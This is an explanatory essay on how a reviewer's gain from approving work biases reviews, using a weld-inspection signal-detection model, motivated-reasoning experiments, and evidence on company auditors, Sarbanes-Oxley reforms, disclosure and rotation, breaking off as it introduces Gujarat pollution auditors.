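# Oversight when the reviewer gains from approving the work

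## How a gain from approval can change a review

In a review, someone checks a piece of work and can approve it or send it back. Accountants review companies' books, scientists review each other's papers, and programmers review changes to each other's code. People and AI models now also review a large amount of work by AI models. Reviews are meant to stop bad work, but reviewers often gain when the work passes, because its maker pays them, they made it themselves, or they need it finished.

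Suppose an inspector examines X-ray images of the welds on a gas pipeline and decides whether each weld passes or has to be cut out and redone. The images are not conclusive, because some sound welds look bad and some cracked ones look fine. The welding contractor then starts paying the inspector a bonus for each weld that passes. Although the welds and images are the same as before, the inspector may now knowingly pass doubtful welds, look at the images less closely, or sincerely come to believe that the doubtful welds are sound. All of this looks like leniency from outside, but a remedy that works on an inspector who knowingly passes doubtful welds can fail on one who believes they are sound.

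### Four sources of leniency

The bonus is an *approval gain*, meaning anything a reviewer gets when the work passes. Payment is the simplest kind, but dependence works similarly. An inspector who hopes for the contractor's next job has a reason to pass welds even if no payment depends on any particular weld. Legal independence rules for company auditors target ties like this.

*Self-review* means judging work one made or helped make. A welder who inspects their own welds gains credit and avoids embarrassment when the welds pass. Apart from these gains, the welder also starts the inspection fairly confident, often with good reason, because they would have fixed any fault they had noticed.

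Saved effort is a gain from approval that is easier to overlook than money. Rejecting a weld means a written report, an argument with the foreman and a second X-ray, so approving it saves the inspector an afternoon. Skimming the inspection also saves time, but it does so whichever verdict follows, so that saving isn't a gain from approval. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of psychological experiments, describes people as trading accuracy against mental effort when they choose how to think through a problem, which can happen even when they don't want a particular answer.

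The remaining source, *shared errors*, does not depend on the reviewer gaining from approval. If the welder and the inspector learned from the same manual, and the manual wrongly lists a certain shadow as harmless, the welder will leave the flaw in and the inspector will pass it. Removing the bonus would not prevent this, and a second inspector trained on the same manual would add less protection than one trained independently.

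### The decision to approve

A small model makes the effect of a gain exact. Approving good work is worth V. Approving bad work costs L. Rejecting is worth nothing either way. If p is the probability, given everything the reviewer has seen, that the work is bad, then approving is worth (1 − p)V − pL on average. A disinterested reviewer approves when that is above zero, which is the same as

p < V / (V + L).

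A reviewer who also gains b from a yes adds b to the value of approving, and so approves when

p < (V + b) / (V + L).

Suppose a good weld in the ground is worth 1, a bad one is worth −9, and the inspector's bonus for passing a weld is worth 1. An inspector with no bonus passes a weld when the chance of a fault is below 0.10, and the bonus raises that threshold to 0.20.

The model assumes that the inspector counts the pipeline's losses in full and adds the bonus on top. This is a favorable assumption, because many reviewers feel only a fraction of the harm that bad work does to others. If the inspector gives V and L half weight, the same bonus moves the threshold to 0.30, and at a tenth weight the inspector passes everything. So the size of a gain means little unless we also know how much of the loss the reviewer bears.

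Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for electronic signals, can help explain what the higher threshold does. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, apply it to questions such as whether a patient has glaucoma or an aircraft wing has a crack. They place the evidence in each case on a single scale. Good and bad cases overlap on that scale, and the person deciding picks a cut-off.

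In this example, each X-ray image gets a score for how bad the weld looks. Scores for good welds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for bad welds follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. One weld in five is bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a weld with score x is bad are (0.2/0.8) × e^(2x − 2). A weld with a score of about 0.59 therefore has a 0.10 probability of being bad, and a weld with a score of exactly 1 has a 0.20 probability.

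The disinterested inspector uses a cut-off of 0.59, passing about 8% of the bad welds and wrongly rejecting about 28% of the good ones. With the bonus, the cut-off is 1 and both figures are about 16%. The bonus therefore doubles the rate of *missed defects* (bad work that the reviewer approves), but it also reduces the share of good welds rejected.

Swets and colleagues give a general formula for the best cut-off, which multiplies the ratio of good to bad cases by a ratio of what is at stake in each. With the weld figures, the cut-off is 4/9 without the bonus and 1 with it. The disinterested inspector sends a weld back if a bad weld is at least 4/9 as likely as a good one to produce its image, while the inspector with the bonus does so only if a bad weld is at least as likely as a good one to produce it.

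### Threshold shift and lost discrimination

So far, the bonus has caused a *threshold shift*, meaning that the reviewer approves on weaker evidence of quality but still tells good work from bad as well as before. The ability to tell them apart is called *discrimination*. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of bad work rejected against the share of good work rejected at every possible cut-off. AUROC is also how often the inspector would correctly pick out the bad weld when shown one good weld and one bad weld chosen at random. A perfect inspector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The weld inspector scores 0.92 with or without the bonus, because the bonus does not change how the images rank.

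Now let the inspector also hurry, so that the two groups of scores lie only 1.5 apart, and let the inspector allow for this in judging p. AUROC falls to about 0.86. At the 0.20 threshold, missed defects reach about 23%. (An inspector who hurried without realising it, and kept the old cut-off score of 1, would miss about 31%.)

| Inspector | Passes a weld when p is below | Bad welds passed | Good welds rejected | AUROC | Verdicts that are correct | Net value per 1,000 welds |
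|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no bonus | 0.10 | 8% | 28% | 0.92 | 76% | 435 |
| Careful, with bonus | 0.20 | 16% | 16% | 0.92 | 84% | 387 |
| Hasty, with bonus | 0.20 | 23% | 23% | 0.86 | 77% | 211 |
| Hasty, bonus removed | 0.10 | 10% | 42% | 0.86 | 65% | 289 |

The last column gives 1 point for each good weld passed and takes away 9 for each bad one, leaving out the inspector's bonus. The careful inspector without a bonus is clearly the best of the four on this score, but comes third on the share of correct verdicts, behind even the hasty inspector with a bonus. The rankings differ because most welds are good, so more approvals tend to mean more correct verdicts, while passing one bad weld cancels the points from nine good ones. A study that reports only a reviewer's accuracy could therefore show an improvement where the gain from approving had done harm. The approval rate is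 also misleading, because it falls from 70% to 66% when the inspector with the bonus begins to hurry.

A reviewer's rates of rejecting bad work (H) and good work (FA, for false alarms) are enough to separate the two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies signal detection to language models, gives the standard formulas. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and the threshold's position is c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. For the careful inspector, d′ is 2 in both rows while c moves from −0.41 to 0. Haste then lowers d′ to 1.5 and leaves c at 0. These formulas assume bell curves of equal width, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that AUROC does not. Asking reviewers for confidence ratings helps because the ratings supply several points on the ROC curve, whereas a yes or no supplies only one.

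The distinction matters because recalibration can correct a threshold shift. The careful inspector still ranks the welds correctly, so the pipeline's owner can ask for the scores and apply the 0.59 cut-off without the inspector's help. The owner can also pay the same amount for a rejection as for a pass, which cancels b exactly, or fine the inspector for missed defects. In the model, an expected fine of 10 for each bad weld passed brings the threshold back to 0.10. If the owner finds missed defects through *back-checks* (independent rechecks of a sample of verdicts) on one weld in ten, the fine has to be 100.

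None of this restores the hasty inspector's lost ability to tell good welds from bad. The inspector never took in the information that separates some bad welds from good ones, and no threshold can replace it. In the table's last row, the bonus is gone and the threshold is back at 0.10, but the owner still gets only 289, compared with 435 under a careful inspector. Bringing missed defects back down to 8% would mean rejecting about 46% of the good welds.

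Better evidence helps, as does more careful use of it. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided and then, months later, with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. Their AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 20%, that meant finding 80 of every 100 cancers instead of 67. Accountability can also help, depending on when people learn of it. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people showed less bias when they knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgments. Telling them after they had seen the evidence made no difference. This suggests that an inspector should be told about the back-checks before looking at the images.

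Real reviewers' thresholds do shift, sometimes for reasons unrelated to gain. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's stated requirements, in 4,551 judgments. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and when it broke one, the customer review that exposed the fault was always shown to the model. The researchers varied the explanation of how the assistant had reached its answer, from none to a long one claiming that it had verified every requirement. They also varied whether each customer review included the restaurant's name.

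The checkers caught at least 99% of the errors in every condition, but the long accounts changed how they treated correct answers. The most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct answers when it saw no account and 96% when it saw a detailed one, which means its threshold moved toward rejection. Because the checkers caught nearly every error, the experiment had little room to detect a change in how well they could tell correct answers from wrong ones, and it does not settle what would happen with errors that are hard to see. It does show that a reviewer's verdicts can change greatly while the work and the evidence stay the same.

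### When the estimate itself moves

So far the inspector has known the odds and accepted worse ones for money. The third way a gain can change a review is through *motivated reasoning*, in which people weigh evidence so that it supports the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. The inspector with the bonus might keep the honest threshold of 0.10 but sincerely estimate a weld's chance of a fault at 0.09 when it is really 0.18.

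Kunda argued that wanting a conclusion affects reasoning by influencing which memories, rules and comparisons come to mind. People still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can. So an inspector who gets a bonus for approving a weld will still fail it if it has a gaping crack. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of later work, likewise finds that the effect is most common where information is ambiguous.

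A threshold shift also changes decisions on the doubtful welds, which makes it hard to distinguish from a biased estimate of the odds of a fault. The two can produce identical decisions. Suppose one inspector keeps a threshold of 0.10 but takes the odds of a fault to be 4/9 of what they are, while another sees the odds correctly but has moved the threshold to 0.20. Both will pass and reject the same welds, and AUROC stays at 0.92 for both. If the wish to approve distorts the inspector's reading of some images more than others, the welds are ranked less accurately and discrimination also falls.

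In the experiments in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019), people sampled evidence about whether they were in a state that brought more rewards than losses or the reverse. They could not influence which state they were in, and they earned most by judging it correctly. They still leaned toward the pleasant answer, needed a smaller proportion of supporting evidence to reach it, and stopped sampling sooner when they did. In the model's terms, b was zero because giving the pleasant answer earned nothing in itself, so wanting it to be true was enough to bias their judgment. A reviewer who simply needs the work to be good may be biased in the same way.

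A reviewer who stops early also sees less of the work, so motivated reasoning can make them worse at telling good work from bad. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* offers similar evidence from simple visual tasks. Across four experiments, motivation changed people's responses and where they looked, and where they looked accounted for the differences in how well they could tell things apart.

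The closest laboratory parallel to a paid reviewer is an experiment in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023). Online participants advised a client on two gambles. Product A paid $2 with probability 0.6. Product B paid $2 with probability 0.8 or 0.4, each equally likely. Each adviser saw one random draw from B as a clue, and earned 15 cents for recommending the product the experimenters had chosen. Without the clue, both products have an expected value of $1.20, so an adviser who ignores it sees no conflict between earning the 15 cents and serving the client.

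Some advisers learned about the commission first and some saw the clue first, but all had both facts before they chose. When the two conflicted, 79% of those who learned about the commission first recommended the product that paid them, against 62% of those who saw the clue first. An adviser who was knowingly trading the client's interest against 15 cents should give the same advice in either order, so a threshold shift alone cannot explain the gap. Part of it may be ordinary inattention to whatever comes second. The advisers' stated beliefs are stronger evidence that the commission affected how they read the clue, because these beliefs stayed closer to even odds when the clue went against the commission than when it agreed with it. However, the experimenters asked for those beliefs after the advice, so some may be after-the-fact justifications. Seeing the clue first reduced the problem but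 did not remove it, since 62% is still a high figure.

Motivated reasoning also weakens some remedies for a threshold shift. A fine for missed defects works less well on inspectors who sincerely believe the weld is sound, because they do not expect to pay it. Asking them whether the bonus affects them is also of little use. Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji, in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, cite studies in which about 85% of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer. In other work they describe, people who had learned about self-serving bias began to expect it in others but still not in themselves.

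### What a study must hold fixed

Reviewers who gain from approving work and approve a lot of it are easy to find, but showing that the gain is the cause requires ruling out other explanations. First, the reviewers have to judge the same work or be assigned work at random, since a contractor with good welders will have a high pass rate under any inspector. Second, they have to see the same evidence, because an inspector who works closely with one contractor may know things that the weld images leave out. Third, the gain has to be assigned at random or by a rule outside the parties' control. Contractors who can choose their inspectors will tend to choose lenient ones, so payment and leniency would be correlated even if no inspector had ever changed a verdict for money.

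It is better for a study to let the inspector's effort vary and measure it than to hold it constant. If the bonus makes the inspector hurry, the haste is part of the bonus's effect, and requiring everyone to spend ten minutes on each image would hide it.

The researchers also need to know which work was bad from a source other than the review. Swets and colleagues warn that a test looks better than it is when its own results help decide what counts as the truth. They add that thorough checks often reach only the cases that a test has flagged. Reviews tend to have the opposite gap, because a bad weld that passes may leak one day, but nobody finds out whether a scrapped weld was sound. Without both error rates, the researchers can't compute d′ or c, so they can't tell a threshold shift from lost discrimination.

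Self-review adds a difficulty because the maker of a piece of work both wants it to be good and already believes that it is. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a general problem in the field, which is that a prior belief and a wish usually favor the same conclusion and produce the same pattern in the data. They cite an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024) as one way forward. Participants first said separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of that policy, with only some of them knowing its result. Belief and desire each contributed to the bias. For the welder, a comparable test would vary the reward for a pass while keeping the welder's own work and confidence in it the same. If verdicts on the same images became more lenient as the reward rose, neither prior confidence nor a faulty manual could explain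 the change.

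## Company auditors paid by the companies they audit

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits them by checking the figures and giving an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on a "clean" opinion, which is the auditor's approval, because managers often gain from making profits look higher than they are. US securities laws dating from the 1930s require every company with publicly traded shares to have an audit and to pay for it, so the auditor works for the company whose accounts it judges.

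### What the auditor gains

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, gave audit committees at companies listed on a US stock exchange the power to appoint, pay and dismiss the auditor. Committee members are directors who do not otherwise work for the company. The committee still pays the auditor with the company's money, though, and the auditor still deals with the managers day to day. An auditor who gives a critical opinion can also lose the client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research in which companies were more likely to change auditors after receiving a critical opinion.

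A clean opinion is valuable to an accounting firm even when the audit fee is fixed, because it makes the client more likely to stay. Suppose a firm makes $500,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for six more years, and that a critical opinion would raise the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points. The firm's approval gain, or the value to it of approving the accounts, is then 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000.

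The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) says more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to its international ethics code for accountants. The 2025 edition, IESBA (2025), names five threats to an accountant's judgment. Self-interest is a financial or other stake in the result. Self-review is relying on earlier work by oneself or one's firm without evaluating it properly. Advocacy is promoting a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. Familiarity is sympathy that grows out of a long or close relationship. Intimidation is pressure, real or perceived, that deters the accountant from acting objectively.

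The code treats the usual arrangement, in which the client negotiates and pays the fee, as a self-interest threat and possibly an intimidation threat. It permits the arrangement, noting that users of accounts generally accept it, but limits it in two main ways. First, auditors may not charge a contingent fee, one that depends on the result of the audit. Second, if a listed company or other "public interest entity" supplies more than 15% of an accounting firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm must give up the audit unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying on would serve the public interest.

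Neither rule removes the $600,000 in the example, which comes from keeping the client and could be a tiny share of a large firm's income. It may be a large share of one partner's, however. The code recognizes this as a threat and suggests safeguards, such as making sure that the client's fees do not significantly influence the partner's pay, but it sets no percentage limit for partners. (Firms that evaluate AI models for the companies that build them can face a similar dependence.)

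Self-review arises when an accounting firm audits figures it helped to produce. Suppose its valuation team values a client's patents at $50 million, and its audit team then has to decide whether that figure is reasonable. Rejecting it would embarrass colleagues and might end the valuation work, so the firm gains from approval. The two teams may also make the same errors, because they probably learned the same valuation method. As a safeguard, the code suggests having a different firm redo the valuation, which deals with both problems. It also suggests moving the audit to colleagues who took no part in the valuation, but this leaves the firm's gain and its methods in place.

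### Whether auditors believe their own leniency

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people who work for an interested party can still judge impartially. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms took part, and nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a retailer sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income in the first year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that an outside investor had hired them. They then said whether they accepted the company's accounting and what they thought the right figures were.

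Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. That is about two extra approvals for every five auditors, from a single line about who had hired them. The auditors' own figures also leaned toward the company, but not by a statistically significant amount. (The article gives F = 4.07 and p = 0.081 for this comparison, which do not match, since that F would give a p of about 0.046.)

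These auditors had reasons to be cautious. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". This may explain why both groups rejected most of the accounting, even though real audits nearly always end in a clean opinion. The experiment kept the work and the evidence the same and varied only the role. But because the cases had no agreed answers, it can't show which group was closer to the truth, or whether working for the company made auditors worse at telling good accounting from bad. There was also no money at stake in the answers.

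The other two experiments used real payments, with members of the public and students in place of auditors. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and seller each stated publicly what they thought the company was worth. Their agents endorsed or revised these figures, and stated the most the buyer should consider paying and the least the seller should consider accepting. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

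Each agent also gave an estimate that only the experimenters saw. The experimenters asked for it to be as impartial as possible and paid an extra $3 to any agent whose estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, a figure set by eight accounting and finance professors.

The second experiment varied how the agents earned the rest of their money. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price favored their side. The rest received $3 plus a "future business" payment of $0 to $10, which their buyer or seller chose afterwards. In the third experiment, every agent received a flat $9, and the researchers varied how much contact agents had with the person they worked for. Some never met that person, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes getting to know them.

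| Average figure given by agents, $ million | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: most the buyer should consider paying | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Experiment 2: least the seller should consider accepting | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| Experiment 2: private estimate | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Experiment 3: most the buyer should consider paying | 12.2 | 21.4 | 9.2 |
| Experiment 3: least the seller should consider accepting | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
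| Experiment 3: private estimate | 11.3 | 16.5 | 5.2 |

Agents could have lied in their public figures to help their side or please the person they worked for. A slanted private estimate could do neither, and it was less likely to earn the $3. So if the agents had known that their public figures were slanted, the gap should have shrunk sharply in private. In the second experiment, it was as wide in private as in public, which suggests that most agents believed their public figures.

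The agents also underestimated how far off they were. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their private estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the third experiment, 57% of agents chose to bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of all agents were that close.

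The agents gave their private estimates after their public figures, so some may have wanted to look consistent, even to an experimenter. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. The three-dollar reward for accuracy was also small. Because every agent was offered it, the experiments show that the bias persisted despite the payment, but not how much the payment reduced it.

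The results give less support to the idea that money causes the bias. The agents' pay had no significant effect on their private estimates, and agents on a flat fee also leaned toward their side. Agents who never met the buyer or seller they worked for were somewhat less biased, but the difference was not significant. Taking a side was enough to bias them, perhaps because people who have argued for a high price remember the reasons for one more easily. With 56 agents split among six combinations of role and pay, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. In the commission experiment by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, a role taken on early also influenced later judgments, but money did matter.

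### Moral seduction and the forces against it

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues use this kind of evidence to explain audit failure more broadly. They argue that pressures on auditors to slant their conclusions build up so gradually that most auditors do not notice, a process they call "moral seduction". In their hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year the company goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the company will fix it, and by the fourth the auditor and the company are both hiding what they did.

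Another part of the account is that people seem readier to accept a self-serving figure from someone else than to propose one themselves. Auditors mostly judge figures that the company has prepared, so the article recommends that they make independent assessments and not just approve the company's figures. The experiment with auditors tested something similar by having half of them give their own figures before deciding whether to accept the company's. The order had no detectable effect on approvals, which is a reason to doubt that the change would help much on its own.

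If most auditors who approve bad accounts sincerely believe the accounts are sound, penalties for knowingly approving them address little of the problem. In that case, investigators would also be unlikely to find an email in which an auditor admits to trading a clean opinion for consulting work.

Critics reply that accounting firms have a lot to lose. In the earlier example, suppose that approving bad accounts carries a 2% chance of lawsuits and lost clients costing the firm $50 million. The expected loss is $1 million, which exceeds the $600,000 gain. A large firm also has more clients to lose than a small one. The firm can also guard against bias that partners don't notice in themselves, by having partners with no tie to the client check the audit or by lowering the pay of those whose audits turn out badly.

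Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that lawsuits are uncertain and come years later, while an unhappy client is an immediate problem. They add that an audit partner's incentives can differ from the firm's, and that internal checks can fail when the firm's leaders want the client's business. Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but senior managers overruled its recommendations on Enron.

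Professional norms may also restrain auditors. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King 2000, published in final form in 2002) tested this with 44 pairs of university students. In each pair, a "manager" chose one of three levels of theft from investors while an "auditor" on a flat fee simultaneously predicted the level. Predicting low theft made the audit cheaper but less likely to catch the theft. An auditor who missed it might have to pay damages, and learned the amount only at the end. Trusting the manager therefore brought an immediate gain and a delayed, uncertain cost, much as in a real audit.

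In half the pairs, managers could send nonbinding promises of low theft and build a record of good behavior in early rounds that did not affect pay. This raised the share of auditors' predictions at the lowest theft level from 42% to 68%, although managers chose that level only 24% of the time either way. King then put some auditors in groups whose members worked together during the instructions and knew that the others would learn who had incurred the most damages. With both the promises and the group, the share of predictions at the lowest theft level fell to 48%.

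King concludes that group pressure neutralized the bias. But managers in that condition chose the lowest level of theft only 25% of the time, so the auditors were still far too trusting, though no longer much more so than without the promises. The significance tests also treat some 200 decisions per condition as independent, though they came from only 11 auditors. King reports that counting each auditor once gives the same pattern with weaker significance.

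The threat of embarrassment gave the auditors more to lose by missing a problem (a defect, in the weld example), so they became more cautious. It gave them no new information about which managers were honest. The added caution helps if an auditor is too lenient overall, but an audit team can also develop a norm of keeping the client happy, and group pressure would then make its auditors more lenient.

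### Auditors who also sold consulting

Accounting firms used to sell their audit clients many other services, including computer systems and internal auditing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues put these "non-audit" services at 66% of the major firms' revenues and 70% of their profits by 1999. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, proposed banning several of them for audit clients. After heavy lobbying by the accounting firms, the SEC settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. These disclosures began in early 2001 and let researchers test whether companies that paid their auditors more for consulting tended to have weaker audits.

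Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, found more signs of earnings management at companies that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing. These companies were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which managers can sometimes do by adjusting the books. They also had larger "discretionary accruals". Accruals are differences between profit and cash, such as a sale that a company records before the customer pays. The discretionary part is what remains after subtracting the amount that a statistical model predicts is normal for the business. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs. However, companies that spent heavily on other services were not more likely to meet other profit targets.

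DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern warnings, which auditors add to their opinions when they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business. Managers usually want to avoid these warnings, so if consulting fees made auditors lenient, companies that paid higher consulting fees should have received fewer of them. The researchers found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They concluded that the risk of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighs the gain from pleasing a client.

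*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* likewise found no link between non-audit fees and going-concern warnings among manufacturers in financial trouble. In that sample, however, companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to receive a warning.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are more direct evidence that an audit missed something. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. Fees for designing financial computer systems and for internal audit work, both of which Congress had by then banned, had no significant positive link to restatements. Fees for unspecified other services had some link. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work restated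 less often.

The tax result fits the auditing profession's main defense of these services, which is that knowing the client improves the audit. An accountant who has worked through a company's tax affairs may recognize a strange transaction that an outsider would miss. The auditor could therefore become better at telling sound accounts from faulty ones, even if the consulting fees also make the auditor more willing to approve. These two effects could cancel out, so finding no overall link between fees and audit quality doesn't show that the fees are harmless. The tax result might also arise because companies with well-run finance departments buy more tax advice and make fewer mistakes, whoever audits them.

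The other results have the same problem, because nobody assigned the fees at random. A company that is growing fast or buying other businesses tends to need more consulting. Its accruals are also harder to predict, so it can look suspicious on Frankel and colleagues' measures even if the auditor was not lenient. A high audit fee might make an auditor dependent, but it might also pay for more hours of checking or reflect a client that was already in trouble. That would explain why higher fees went with more going-concern warnings among the struggling manufacturers. The ratio of consulting fees to audit fees is also hard to interpret. IESBA's code lets a firm lower its audit fee when its other work for the client has saved it time, so the ratio can rise because the audit has become more efficient.

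The measures of audit quality also have weaknesses. Going-concern warnings arise mostly at companies close to failure, where auditors are most likely to be sued for staying silent. Auditors might be strict with those companies and still accept questionable profit figures from healthy ones. Estimates of discretionary accruals include any error in the model that predicts normal accruals. These studies are weak evidence that consulting fees do widespread harm, but they are even weaker evidence that the fees are harmless.

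### Telling investors about the conflict

Disclosure lets investors discount the opinion of an auditor who has a stake in the client, without changing the fees or the choice of auditor. But it may also change how the conflicted person behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in an experiment with jars of coins. One participant, who saw a jar only briefly and from a distance, guessed the coins' value and earned more for a more accurate guess. An adviser who had examined the jar up close sent a suggestion. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses were told about this incentive.

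Advisers whose conflict was disclosed gave higher suggestions than those whose conflict stayed hidden. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure. One possible reason, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, is that professionals feel freer to give biased advice once the recipient knows about their interest. Advisers might also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

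An adviser in the coin-jar experiment has no license to lose and no accounting rules to follow, and can name almost any figure. An auditor mostly chooses between approving the company's accounts and asking for changes, and may have to defend the choice in court, so exaggeration is less of a danger. Readers of an audit opinion still face the same problem, though, because an auditor's large consulting fees don't by themselves show how much less to trust a clean opinion.

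Investors responded a little when the fee disclosures appeared. *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, a summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, the magazine of Frankel's own business school, reports that shares in companies with larger non-audit fees than expected tended to do worse than others on the first day. The researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for riskier audits. Disclosure can therefore put some pressure on companies through their share prices, even if it doesn't make the auditor less biased.

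### Bans and rotation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars accounting firms from selling certain services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuations and internal audit work. Most of these services would leave the firm auditing its own work, so the bans address self-review as well as the incentive created by consulting fees. Firms may still sell tax services to these companies if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms' completed audits and can punish firms. The board can also grant exemptions from the bans case by case.

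The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must also hand over to someone else after five years. An accounting firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. This restriction weakens auditors' incentive to please a future employer, but only for the most senior jobs.

The bans reduced the consulting money. *Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management in the Pre-SOX and Post-SOX Eras* documents a large drop in non-audit services between 2000–2001 and 2004–2005, and treats auditors as more likely to have been compromised beforehand where the drop was larger. Companies with larger drops had larger discretionary accruals before the Act, but only accruals that lowered reported profit. This could be a sign of lenient auditing, because managers sometimes understate profit in a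 good year so that they can add the difference back in a bad one, but it could also be a sign of cautious accounting. After Enron, most people were worried about inflated profit instead.

It is even harder to tell whether the Act improved audits, because it changed so much at once. In *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, a reply to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, Nelson (2006) argued that they had paid too little attention to the Act's effect on the companies themselves. The Act makes chief executives and finance chiefs answerable for their company's accounts and increases the penalties for fraud. If managers then submit fewer bad accounts, fewer will get past the auditor, even if the auditor is as lenient as before. A fall in accounting scandals after 2002 would therefore not show that the independence rules had worked.

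Partner rotation is meant to interrupt the sequence in the moral seduction account, because a new partner has no past decisions of their own to defend. But the new partner inherits the firm's past opinions and its wish to keep the client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues therefore want companies to change accounting firms on a fixed schedule, perhaps every five years, and to have no power to dismiss them in between. In the earlier example, this would remove almost all of the $600,000 gain, because the firm could no longer win more years of work by giving a clean opinion, though doing so might still help it win other business.

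Opponents of compulsory rotation of audit firms point to the cost of changing firms and the mistakes a new auditor might make while learning the business. Changing firms could make the auditor stricter but worse at telling good accounts from bad. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite several studies in which audits got worse as the auditor's relationship with the company lengthened, but acknowledge that research on compulsory rotation is mixed.

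The United Kingdom has gone further than partner rotation. Accountancy Age's *Audit Reform* (2016) describes new rules on audit tendering and firm rotation for "public interest" companies, along with wider bans on auditors selling them other services. These measures can conflict, because when a company has to replace its auditor, some of the few firms large enough to do the job may already be selling it services that an auditor may not provide. According to Accountancy Age, accounting firms were deciding company by company whether to stay eligible for the audit.

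Even with rotation, the company or its directors still choose the next auditor, and they may be less likely to pick a firm known for being strict. *Accounting's Big Lie*, from the US advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), discusses having a regulator, stock exchange or insurance company assign the auditor instead. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe Joshua Ronen's proposal that companies buy insurance against losses from inaccurate accounts. The insurer would hire the auditor, because it would have to pay for any errors the auditor missed. There is little direct evidence from company audits on how such a change would work, but a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment and payment from a central pool.

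## Changing who pays the reviewer: pollution auditors and bond raters

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor check their pollution every year. The auditor visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A bad report can lead to a fine or closure. The plant chose and paid its auditor, as companies do when their accounts are audited.

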